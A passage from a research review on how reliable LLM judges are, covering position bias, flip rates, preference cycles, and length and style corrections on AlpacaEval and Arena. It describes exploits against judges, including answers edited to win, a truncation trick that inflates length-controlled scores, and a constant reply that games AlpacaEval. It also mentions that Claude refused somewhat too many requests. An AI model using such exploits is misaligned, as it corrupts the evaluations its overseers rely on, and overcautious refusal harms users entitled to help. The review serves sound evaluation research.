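Jeong and colleagues explain their result by analogy with a job interview. An interviewer choosing between two research engineers may pick the more fluent speaker, even if the other has stronger technical skills, because fluency is the difference that stands out. Jeong and colleagues also cite psychological studies from the 1970s in which people simplified complex choices by looking at limited information.

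Forcing a judge to choose adds to the problem because, when two answers follow the instructions equally well, their tone may be the only difference left. Two findings fit this explanation. Ties were rare in Tripathi and colleagues' pairwise tests, and in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges gave two answers almost equal scores but still picked winners, often inconsistently.

Another, simpler explanation is that scores are coarse. Suppose a judge values a confident tone at 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. Two answers that differ only in tone will usually round to the same score, but a judge that has to choose between them will pick the confident one every time. The judge's preference is the same in both formats, but rounding usually hides it in separate scores. This would also explain why pairwise judging does better on ordinary answers, since rounding hides small differences in quality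 too.

Coarse scores can't fully explain the gap between formats, though. On LLMBar, Jeong and colleagues weighted each possible score by the probability the judge gave it, which preserves fractions, and the gap remained. They also ran a control for PRePair in which the judge wrote the same kind of evaluation for each answer but could see both answers. GPT-4o-mini was right 68.7% of the time in the control and 78.1% when it evaluated each answer in isolation. Both versions end in a forced choice, so seeing the other answer during the evaluation was enough to lower this judge's accuracy. GPT-4o was equally accurate in both versions.

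When pairwise judges chose the worse answer, they had often identified its flaw but given it too little weight. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations for 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 of the explanations accurately described the flaw.

*FairJudge* trains a judge to reduce the disagreement between the two formats. During training, the judge sees the same answers side by side and separately, and is rewarded when its preferences and scores agree. This should make the judge more consistent, but the reward contains no information about which format was right.

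### Why MENLO favours side-by-side grading

Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *MENLO*, a study from Meta. They collected 6,423 pairs of answers in 47 language varieties. Native speakers graded each answer from 1 to 5 on one of four qualities: fluency, tone, local tone or local factual accuracy. Eight LLM judges then graded a held-out set of 1,766 pairs, seeing either one answer at a time or both together.

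The researchers measured how well each judge's grades matched the human grades using Macro-F1, which counts each of the five grades equally. They also measured preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge's two grades imply the same win, loss or tie as the human grades. Showing both answers raised Macro-F1 by up to 12.4 percentage points and preference accuracy by up to 18.0, and every judge improved on both. Adding three graded examples to the pointwise prompt helped much less. Even so, the best judge without further training, GPT-4.1, reached a preference accuracy of only 59.2%.

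The choice of judge doesn't explain the clash. Llama-3.3-70B gained the full 18 points in MENLO, and it is also the large Llama judge whose preferences flipped 38% of the time in Tripathi and colleagues' test. The tasks differ in several other ways:

- MENLO's judges never had to choose. They gave each answer its own grade, could give both the same one, and the researchers worked out the preference afterwards. The judges had the benefit of contrast without having to name a winner.
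- The human annotators also saw both answers together. A judge working side by side was imitating people in the same situation, which may raise its agreement with them whether or not their grades were better for it.
- The answers were ordinary outputs from strong models, with no planted distractors. Noticeable differences between such answers probably go with real differences in quality more often than not.
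- Tone was one of the qualities being graded. A judge that responds to tone is doing its job in MENLO and failing in Tripathi and colleagues' test.

The absence of planted distractors is probably the most important difference, because Jeong and colleagues found the same reversal within one study. With their GPT judges, pairwise judging did worse than separate scoring on the adversarial pairs and better on the ordinary ones, both on MT-Bench, where the judges could call a tie, and on RewardBench, where they had to choose. Seeing outputs side by side seems to make judges more sensitive to all differences, which improves their accuracy when the differences reflect quality and reduces it when someone has planted misleading ones.

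In a follow-up, Whitehouse and colleagues trained a small judge to grade pairs and used its grades as the reward for training Qwen3-4B. In ten languages, a different LLM judge scored the trained model's improvement at 0.86 points on the five-point scale. Human raters also found an improvement, but of only 0.36 points. The researchers suspect that LLM judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native writing.

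### Checking preference rankings against accuracy

A judge that gets many verdicts wrong may still rank models correctly. Remeli and Hardt tested this in *Correct Looks Better* (ICML 2026), using five benchmarks with known answers. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write free-form answers. The judge, usually OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b, saw two answers without a reference answer and picked the one it considered more likely to be correct. Remeli and Hardt then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the verdicts and compared the resulting ranking with a ranking by accuracy.

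On four of the five benchmarks, the two rankings ordered only 6% to 9% of model pairs differently. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, they differed on 4 of the 66 pairs formed by the 12 models tested. They differed on 20% of pairs, or 11 of 55, on the fifth benchmark, SimpleQA. It is a set of short factual questions, and gpt-oss-20b can answer only 4.9% of them itself.

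Remeli and Hardt also had the judge mark each answer separately as correct or incorrect. On SimpleQA this was much worse than pairwise judging, with 21 of the 55 pairs in the wrong order. With a weak judge, pairwise judging did better in three of four cases. With a strong judge, the choice of method made little difference. Averaged over the benchmarks, o3 misordered about 9.5% of pairs in pairwise judging and 7.5% when it marked answers separately. Levtsov and Ustalov found a similar trade-off with standard automatic metrics in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*. Separate scores gave more reliable overall rankings but could underestimate strong models that make rare, serious errors.

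The pairwise rankings are surprisingly accurate, given that in almost 58% of the comparisons both answers were correct or both were wrong. In those cases the judge had to choose based on something other than correctness, yet a ranking built from these comparisons alone still put 84% of model pairs in the right order.

Part of the reason is repetition. Some models keep going after the final answer and repeat themselves, which Remeli and Hardt call echo. To test its effect, they added three copies of the question and answer to one side of 500 pairs and used o3 as the judge. Answer A won 65% of the time without the edit, 29% when the copies were added to A and 81% when they were added to B. When only one answer was correct, the effect fell to 7 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the confidence interval extends to 21 points.

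Repetition was more common in wrong answers, so the judge's tendency to prefer less repetitive answers brought the ranking closer to one based on accuracy. But a developer could remove this surface feature without making the model any more accurate, and it would then no longer help the judge rank accurate answers higher.

Correcting the Bradley–Terry model for length, headers, bold text, lists and self-preference also changed the rankings very little. This is compatible with the findings of Tripathi and colleagues, who edited answers specifically to win. Remeli and Hardt ranked models as they were, and state that they didn't test models optimised for pairwise comparisons. They also removed models whose accuracy was within one percentage point of another's, though they report that their filtering had only a limited effect. Their result is good evidence that pairwise rankings can recover accuracy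 on questions with known answers, when the models differ noticeably and nobody is trying to manipulate the judge.

### Calibrating a judge on a labelled sample

If a judge's preferences are only partly reliable, trusted labels on a small sample can show how much weight to give each one. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes a way to use such labels to estimate how often a trusted source, such as human experts, would prefer model A's output to model B's, while a cheap judge makes most of the comparisons.

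For each prompt, the judge provides a signal $z$ of how strongly it favours A. This can be a direct pairwise score or the difference between two pointwise scores. On the labelled sample, one estimates how often A really wins at each value of $z$. A simple choice is a logistic curve:

$$m(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta z}}$$

The estimated win rate is the average of $m(z)$ over all prompts, including those without labels. In Sood's reanalysis of a public dataset, with scores from 0 to 1, the fitted $\beta$ was 4.26. At that value, a score difference of 0.1 corresponds to a 60% chance that A is better, a difference of 0.5 to an 89% chance, and a tie to a 50% chance.

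The trusted labels in that dataset came from GPT-5, so the reanalysis doesn't test calibration against human labels. The cheap judge was GPT-4.1-nano, which gave 61% of the answers exactly the same score, 0.85. Its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.39). When it gave two answers different scores, it agreed with GPT-5 about which was better in 73.6% of cases.

Sood concludes that the judge is better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. This is reasonable, but the judge scored each answer separately, so the finding doesn't favour the side-by-side format. It suggests that the order of two scores is more useful than their exact values.

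A smaller test compared answers to the same prompt. The judge scored the two answers differently in 26 of 49 pairs and picked the right one in 22 of those. But 18 of the 26 pairs involved a deliberately unhelpful model, and the judge got all 18 right. It got four of the other eight right, which is no better than guessing, though eight pairs are far too few to measure its accuracy.

Calibration also depends on the relationship between the judge's margins and the labels staying the same. Suppose the labelled sample contains only plain-prose answers, and one model then switches to markdown. A judge that is biased towards markdown will give that model larger margins, and the curve will convert them into undeserved wins. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on features such as topic or response length, but this helps only with features that are included and that vary in the labelled sample.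 Evaluators also have to collect new labels when models change their style. Otherwise, a developer who learns what the judge favours can exploit a calibrated judge in much the same way as an uncalibrated one.

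## Repeated judging: verdicts that change and preferences that form cycles

Reversing the order of two answers, or just asking the same question again, can change a judge's verdict even when nobody has altered the answers or tried to exploit the judge. Even a judge that gives the same verdict on a pair every time may have preferences that don't fit into any ranking, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

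### The order of the answers

Position bias is a judge's tendency to prefer whichever answer comes first, or whichever comes second. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) reported that, with ChatGPT as the judge, changing only the order of the answers could make Vicuna-13B beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, it gave the same verdict in both orders only 11% to 16% of the time.

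Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 15 later judges in *Judging the Judges: A Systematic Study of Position Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (a different study from Soumik's, despite the title). They measured three things:

- Repetition stability is the share of repeated runs on an identical prompt that return the most common verdict.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the same answer in both orders.
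- Preference fairness shows which way the inconsistent verdicts lean, from −1 (always towards the first answer) to +1 (always towards the second).

The judges compared many models' answers with a fixed opponent, which was Vicuna-13B on MT-Bench and a human solution on DevBench, a software development benchmark. Five of the 15 judges show the range:

| Judge | Stability, MT-Bench | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
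|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.97 | 0.82 | +0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.96 | 0.82 | +0.01 | 0.76 | +0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.96 | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 1.00 | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.89 | 0.57 | +0.18 | 0.23 | +0.75 |

GPT-4o gave practically the same verdict every time it saw the same prompt, so random variation can't explain why it was inconsistent on 24% of MT-Bench pairs when the order of the answers changed. The direction of this order bias also depends on the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost neutral on MT-Bench but leaned towards the second answer on DevBench.

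The stability figures make the judging look a little more consistent than it is, because they rest on only three runs per prompt. With two possible verdicts, at least two of the three runs always agree, so the lowest possible score is 0.67, and choosing at random between two equally likely verdicts would average 0.75. A score of 0.95 means that one run disagreed with the other two on about 15% of prompts.

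Shi and colleagues also found that judges are more consistent when the answers differ more in quality. Their measure partly guarantees this result, though it is plausible. They inferred the quality gap from how far a model's win rate was from 50%, and counted verdicts that changed with the order of the answers as ties. A judge that was inconsistent on every pair would therefore produce a gap of zero, however different the answers were, and a win rate of 90% is only possible if at least 80% of verdicts are consistent. Xu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they took the gaps between models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard and found the same pattern.

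Position bias persists in some newer judges. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They showed every pair in both orders and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. Claude Opus 4.6 was off by 0.4 percentage points, Gemini 3.1 Pro by 3.8, GPT-5.4 by 8.3 and Qwen 3 8B by 19.2. GPT-4o, released almost two years before GPT-5.4, was off by only 4.5. However, this measure captures only the net lean, so a judge that favours the first answer on half its inconsistent pairs and the second on the other half would score zero.

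Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 12.5 points, although it almost always repeated its verdicts on identical prompts and had shown hardly any position bias in Soumik's test with two copies of one answer. The size of the bias also depends on the dataset. Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by only 4.1 points on MT-Bench, but *BayesJudge* (2026) found that it strongly preferred the second position on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries. *BayesJudge* counted 908 of this judge's comparisons as biased. In 794 of them, the judge chose whichever summary came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.

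Judging in both orders makes it possible to separate a preference for an answer from a preference for a position. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) does this with verdicts from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). If $v_1$ is the verdict in the original order and $v_2$ the verdict after the swap, then

$$q = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{2}, \qquad b = \frac{v_1 + v_2}{2}$$

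where $q$ is the preference for the answer that originally came first and $b$ is the preference for the first position. Suppose the judge calls the first answer much better (+2) and then, after the swap, declares a tie (0). Both $q$ and $b$ equal 1, so half of the original margin came from the position.

Zheng and colleagues counted order-dependent verdicts as ties, which looks reasonable given the results in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) for four judges on JudgeBench. In pairs where the preference changed with the order, the verdict in the original order was correct only 47% to 51% of the time, about as often as guessing. In the other pairs, it was correct 60% to 69% of the time. With a weak judge, however, the rule leaves few verdicts to count. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that 76.2% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts were inconsistent across orders, compared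 with 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

### The same question, fifty times

Swapping the order doesn't show how much a judge varies by chance. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a study from June 2026, Abel Yagubyan had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each. GPT-4o-mini had written one answer in each pair and GPT-4o the other, and Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. The flip rate for a pair is the share of runs that disagree with the most common verdict:

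$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A, n_B, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of runs and the other terms count each verdict. The average was 13.6%, or 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Most pairs were much more stable than this, with medians of 4% and 6%. But for each judge, eight of the 29 pairs (28%) had flip rates above 20%, and one pair reached 56% with GPT-4.1-mini. A rate above 50% is possible because a tie is a third option.

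These flips aren't all chance, because Yagubyan randomised the order of the answers between runs, so the flip rate includes position bias. The answers were also similar in quality, which probably raised the rate. At temperature 0, a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's output, the rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. If the order was still random in those runs, as the paper's description suggests, most of GPT-4o-mini's flips came from sampling rather than from the order.

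The paper also reports a first-position bias for GPT-4o-mini, because answer A won the majority on 21 of 29 pairs. This is doubtful because GPT-4o-mini wrote every answer A and the order of presentation was random, so the judge may have been favouring its own answers or the better ones. On SummEval, *BayesJudge* found that the same model leaned towards the second position.

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict reduces the noise. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time and three runs about 90%, while reaching 95% took 11 runs on average. For the 15 least stable pairs, even 90% took 15 runs. But the majority is only the judge's usual verdict, which may be wrong. The two judges' majorities agreed on 22 of the 29 pairs. Changing the prompt also changed the majority in 5 of 20 cases, although the second prompt differed in more than wording because it also told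 the judge to think step by step.

Yagubyan estimates that a 100-question benchmark would contain about 14 wrong outcomes per run, enough to reverse the ranking of models up to 10 points apart. That probably overstates the risk of a reversal, because flips in opposite directions largely cancel out. If the flips are independent and ties are ignored, they add a standard deviation of at most 3.4 wins per 100 to a model's score. A lead of 52 to 48 could easily disappear in a rerun, but a lead of 60 to 40 rarely would.

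The judges also scored each answer separately 50 times, from 1 to 10. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, yet both judges usually chose a winner in the pairwise test. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise judging can turn a negligible difference into a confident preference.

That may be right, but small gaps don't show that the answers were equally good. Both sets of answers averaged above 9 out of 10, which left little room for a better answer to score higher. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so the difference between two 50-run averages has a standard error of about 0.12. A gap of 0.36 is three times that, so some of the gaps were probably real. On many pairs the judges also returned the same verdict in all 50 runs, which they wouldn't do if they chose at random, though they may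 have consistently preferred a surface feature. A single score is even less informative than a single verdict here, since Yagubyan puts its margin of error at 1.2 points either way.

### Preferences that form cycles

Repeated runs can make each verdict more reliable, but the verdicts may still contradict one another. Preferences are transitive if a judge that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Every ranking depends on transitivity, at least on average. Xu and colleagues tested for it using GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges of 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval's prompts. They ran each comparison twice in each order at temperature 0, averaged the judge's probabilities, and counted an average between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie.

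They then looked for contradictions among three models' answers to the same prompt. A contradiction can be a full cycle or can involve ties, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C, but A beats C. The table gives the share of prompts with a contradiction, with and without the tie band. Without the band, exact ties are very rare, so nearly all contradictions are full cycles.

| Three models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without |
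|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gaps between all three | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| One clear leader, two close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Two close, one clearly behind | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All three close | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The figures that include ties overstate the problem, because a perfectly transitive judge can produce some of these contradictions. If A beats C 51.5% of the time and C beats B 51.5% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A beats B 53% of the time. The first two results count as ties and the third as a win, so the set is classed as non-transitive even though a single ranking explains it exactly. *TrustJudge* (2025) also treats contradictions among ties as violations of rational preference, but a judge that can't detect very small differences will produce them.

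With GPT-4-Turbo, full cycles were most common when all three models were close. This fits a long-standing result in social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes: cycles are common when the alternatives are nearly equal (*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, 2026).

Most of the contradictions also seem to be linked to position bias. For the three close models, 68 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts produced a contradiction. Of these, 67 were among the 588 prompts where the order of the answers changed at least one of the three preferences, and only one was among the 217 prompts where order changed none. Xu and colleagues conclude that position bias isn't the only cause. That is true, but one case is weak evidence that the judge's preferences form cycles even without position bias.

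Reducing position bias doesn't necessarily reduce contradictions. When GPT-4-Turbo reasoned step by step before choosing, the number of prompts unaffected by order rose from 217 to 301, but the number with contradictions also rose, from 68 to 153. Giving it a checklist of evaluation questions for each prompt slightly reduced the number with contradictions, from 68 to 64.

### How the baseline changes the ranking

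A cycle matters most when a leaderboard compares every model with one baseline. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With C as the baseline, B scores 60% and A scores 40%, so B ranks above A even though A beats B directly. Changing the baseline changes the whole order:

| Baseline | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | C (60%) | A (50%) | B (40%) |
| B | A (60%) | B (50%) | C (40%) |
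| C | B (60%) | C (50%) | A (40%) |

Each model comes first once and last once, and no number of extra verdicts would settle the order.

Real leaderboards are much less extreme. Xu and colleagues found no full cycle between models' overall win rates when they averaged both orders. When they used a random order and a single call for each comparison, they found one in which Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Averaging both orders left only milder inconsistencies. For example, GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. The Bradley–Terry model therefore predicts that GPT-4-Turbo also beats Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it actually won 72%.

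The ranking changed with the choice of baseline when Xu and colleagues used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20 rankings, and two rankings agreed on 61% of positions on average. Not all of these differences come from non-transitive preferences, since noise alone can reorder closely matched models.

Their remedy is a round-robin tournament, which compares every model with every other and combines the results using a Bradley–Terry model. In the example above, all three models would win 50% of their comparisons and tie. This is fairer than any of the three baseline rankings, but it hides the cycle, because the Bradley–Terry model would predict an even split for pairs that actually split 60 to 40. The result also depends on which models take part. If an exact copy of B joins the tournament, A takes the lead because it now has two opponents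 that it usually beats. A wins 53% of its comparisons, both copies of B win 50% and C wins 47%.

The round-robin brought the ranking slightly closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. With a correction for answer length, Kendall's tau, a measure of rank correlation, rose from 82.1% to 86.3%. Among the 190 pairs that 20 models form, the number ordered differently from Chatbot Arena fell from 17 to 13. Without the length correction, the numbers were 35 and 30, so the correction made a bigger difference than the round-robin.

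Xu and colleagues also propose reducing the number of comparisons with a tournament that works like a binary search. It compares a new model with a random opponent first, and then repeatedly with the model whose estimated strength is closest to the new model's. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 then takes about five opponents instead of 20, and the resulting rankings were nearly as close to Chatbot Arena's as those from the full tournament.

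### Scores that change with the language

Pointwise scoring, in which a judge scores each answer separately, avoids position effects because there is no second answer. It also avoids cycles if each answer gets a single number. But the scores can still shift for irrelevant reasons, such as the prompt's language. Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026), in *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, had six judges score the same outputs of software agents from 0 to 100 on 55 programming tasks, with prompts in eight languages. In 7 of the 15 pairs of judges, which judge gave higher scores depended on the language. GPT-4o's scores were on average 35.6 points higher than GPT-5.4's in English and 11.3 points lower in Spanish.

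The ranking that reverses in the title is a ranking of judges by how highly they score, and a judge that gives higher scores isn't necessarily better. The study doesn't show that the models being judged would change places. If a judge adds the same number of points to every answer in one language, the order of those answers stays the same. The shifts would matter if a benchmark combined scores from different languages or judges. Pairwise judging can't be responsible for the shifts, because no judge in this experiment compared two answers.

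Mahmood and colleagues propose a correction that needs no human labels. For each judge and language, it estimates how far the judge's average score is from the value expected given the judge's and the language's overall averages, then subtracts the difference. By design, this makes the judges' order much more similar across languages. On a second dataset, they report that the correction raised the agreement between a panel of five judges and human preferences from 68.7% to 76.6%. That gain is puzzling because the corrections add up to zero across the judges in each language, so they shouldn't change the panel's average.

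*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that changing the order of the criteria in a rubric can also shift pointwise scores enough to alter rankings. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, switching from a fixed order to a balanced mix of orders changed the top-ranked answer in 21% to 38% of cases. *TrustJudge* reports cases in which a judge gives one answer a lower score than another but prefers it when comparing the two directly.

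## Length and formatting on public leaderboards, and models tuned to win them

Developers choose the length and layout of their models' answers, and they usually know how a public leaderboard ranks them. If a model with long, heavily formatted answers climbs, its win rate alone doesn't show whether content or presentation was responsible. AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena (now called Arena) both try to separate the two by using a regression to estimate how much a surface feature contributes to winning, then removing that contribution. An LLM judge picks the winners on AlpacaEval and human visitors pick them on Arena, so the two corrections adjust for different preferences.

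### How length raised AlpacaEval scores

AlpacaEval's creators randomised the order of the answers from the start but didn't correct for length, because people in their data also favoured longer answers. This became a problem once developers competed on the leaderboard. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model could gain just by writing more. Six models were given an extra instruction, either to answer with as much detail as possible or to be concise while including the necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo was both the judge and the baseline. The table gives win rates in percent, before and after the length correction.

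| Model | Concise | Standard | Verbose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 41.9 | 50.0 → 50.0 | 64.3 → 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 23.0 | 18.3 → 23.7 | 24.6 → 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 21.6 | 15.8 → 30.2 | 23.2 → 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 18.2 | 15.7 → 25.3 | 24.4 → 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 15.8 | 9.2 → 19.3 | 12.8 → 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 4.5 | 2.6 → 5.9 | 2.9 → 6.8 |

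Before the correction, GPT-4 Turbo won only 22.9% of comparisons against its own standard answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose. Such instructions could also change how models ranked. Claude 2.1 normally won 15.7% to Mixtral's 18.3%, but asking Claude 2.1 for more detail raised its win rate to 24.4%. Some of that gain may be deserved, since a detailed answer can be more useful, but users would not consider Claude 2.1 a better model because of one sentence added to the prompt.

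### Setting the length term to zero

The length-controlled win rate is an estimate of how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For a model $m$, a baseline $b$ and a prompt $x$, the regression predicts the log-odds that the judge prefers the model's answer:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_{m,b}\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{\mathrm{sd}(\ell_m - \ell_b)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

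The $\theta$ terms are the general strengths of the two models. In the middle term, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, and the regression divides their difference by its standard deviation. The tanh function then flattens large differences, so going from long to extremely long adds little. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length affects this model's results. In the last term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt for the baseline, and the $\psi$ terms let that difficulty affect the two models differently.

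In an invented case, the strength difference is −0.5, $\phi$ is 0.8 and the prompt term is zero. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76, or about 0.61. The log-odds are then 0.11, which is a 53% chance of winning. With the length term set to zero, the log-odds are −0.5, which is a 38% chance. AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero for all 805 prompts and averages the resulting probabilities.

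The formula keeps two properties of an ordinary win rate. A baseline compared with itself still scores 50%, and swapping the two models turns a score of 38% into 62%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the prompt difficulties once, from all models together, and fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a model to the leaderboard therefore doesn't change the scores of older ones.

The correction reordered the top of the leaderboard. Before it, Snorkel's tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a win rate of 34.9% and ranked above Claude 3 Opus, which had 29.0%. The Snorkel model's answers averaged 2,616 characters, while Claude's averaged 1,388. After the correction, Claude led 40.4% to 30.0%. GPT-4 from June 2023, whose answers were even shorter than Claude's, gained 20 places.

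Length control also brought the ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The comparison covered only 38 models, and the p-value for the improvement was 0.07, so chance could explain it. But Xu and colleagues found a similar improvement in a study of 20 models, where the same correction halved the number of model pairs ordered differently from Arena.

This is slightly surprising, because Arena's human voters also like long answers and its ranking at the time had no correction for length. Removing the effect of length completely should therefore overcorrect. Developers had probably pushed length further on AlpacaEval than on Arena, or the GPT-4 Turbo judge rewarded it more than people did. Either way, agreement with Arena is stronger evidence that the new ranking resembles human votes than that it measures quality apart from length.

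### What length control leaves in

The reported improvement in resistance to manipulation depends partly on how it is measured. Dubois and colleagues measure how much a model's score varies across the three instructions relative to its average score, and this variation fell from about 25% to 10%. In percentage points, the correction worked very well for GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral but much less well for the other four models. The gap between concise and verbose answers from the June 2023 version of GPT-4 fell only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, and for GPT-3.5 Turbo it grew slightly.

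Percentage points somewhat understate how much the gap shrank, because the correction also raised these models' scores, and the same advantage is worth more points nearer to 50%. In log-odds, the gap fell by about 40% for both the older GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. Asking Claude 2.1 for more detail still raised its corrected win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, about the same as GPT-4's standard answers (30.2%). The regression may have removed too little of the length effect, or the longer answers may have been better. The experiment can't separate these explanations because its instruction asked for detail, not just more words.

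Correcting for length can also create a new way to cheat. A developer can cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that are much better than the baseline's and about as long. The short answers lose and the answers of equal length win, so the regression attributes the losses to length and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% and the length-controlled one 25.9%. Adding a penalty on large length coefficients lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate. However, a leaderboard operator would probably notice that most of the answers had been cut short.

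Simpler corrections also have weaknesses. One proposal averages the win rate on prompts where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate on prompts where it wrote less. Truncating answers raised this score by 40.8 points, because a few intact answers could make up one whole group. Dividing the win rate by a function of length limited the gain from truncation to 3.6 points, but this method was more sensitive than length control to requests for longer or shorter answers.

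Length control offers little protection against attacks that don't depend on length. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving every question the same unrelated reply achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

### Style control on Arena

Arena faced similar doubts in 2024, when GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked near the top. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* compared the model's answers with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and found two differences that could explain the votes. GPT-4o-mini had a distinctive style with many lists and line breaks, and Claude refused somewhat too many requests.

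In August 2024, the platform introduced style control, which LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes. It adds four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, for differences in length and in the number of markdown headers, bold passages and lists:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{1 - P(i \text{ beats } j)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \sum_{k=1}^{4}\gamma_k z_k$$

Each $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers' values on one feature, divided by the sum of those values and then normalised. Dividing by the sum makes the difference relative, so before normalisation, answers of 500 and 520 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Each $\gamma_k$ measures how much the feature affects the votes. Arena uses one set of $\gamma$ values for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each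 model.

Suppose two models have equal strength, but one has a total style advantage of 0.3 in log-odds. Its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.3}} \approx 0.574$$

so the style turns an even contest into 57% against 43%. On the Elo-style scale this is 0.3 × 400 / ln 10, or about 52 points. The basic Bradley–Terry model would count those 52 points as strength. With the style terms added, the estimated strengths are equal again, provided that the $\gamma$ values are right.

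The regression can estimate those values because the style gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt. If the wordier model wins more often when its answer is much longer than when it is only a little longer, the regression attributes the difference to length. If the gap were the same in every battle, the votes for that pair could not show whether the wordier model won because of length or because it was stronger.

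The estimated coefficients were:

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |

If the normalisation gives each feature a standard deviation of 1, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal answer, a lead of 43 Elo-style points. Markdown had much less effect once length was in the regression. This fits Soumik's small comparison, in which human readers favoured markdown much less than the Gemini judges did. Without the length term, the markdown coefficients were two to four times as large, presumably because formatted answers tend to be longer and the coefficients therefore included some of the effect of length.

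The correction moved several well-known models. These are their overall ranks, including ties:

| Model | No control | Length only | Markdown only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The changes were similar on a subset of hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from second to a tie for first and GPT-4o-mini fell from fourth to eleventh. LMSYS also lists Llama 3.1 405B among the models that rose substantially, but with full style control it stayed sixth overall and moved only from fourth to third on hard prompts. Claude 3 Opus could be 14th, 8th or 10th depending on which features the analyst controls for, and the votes can't show which rank is correct.

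### Quality that comes with length

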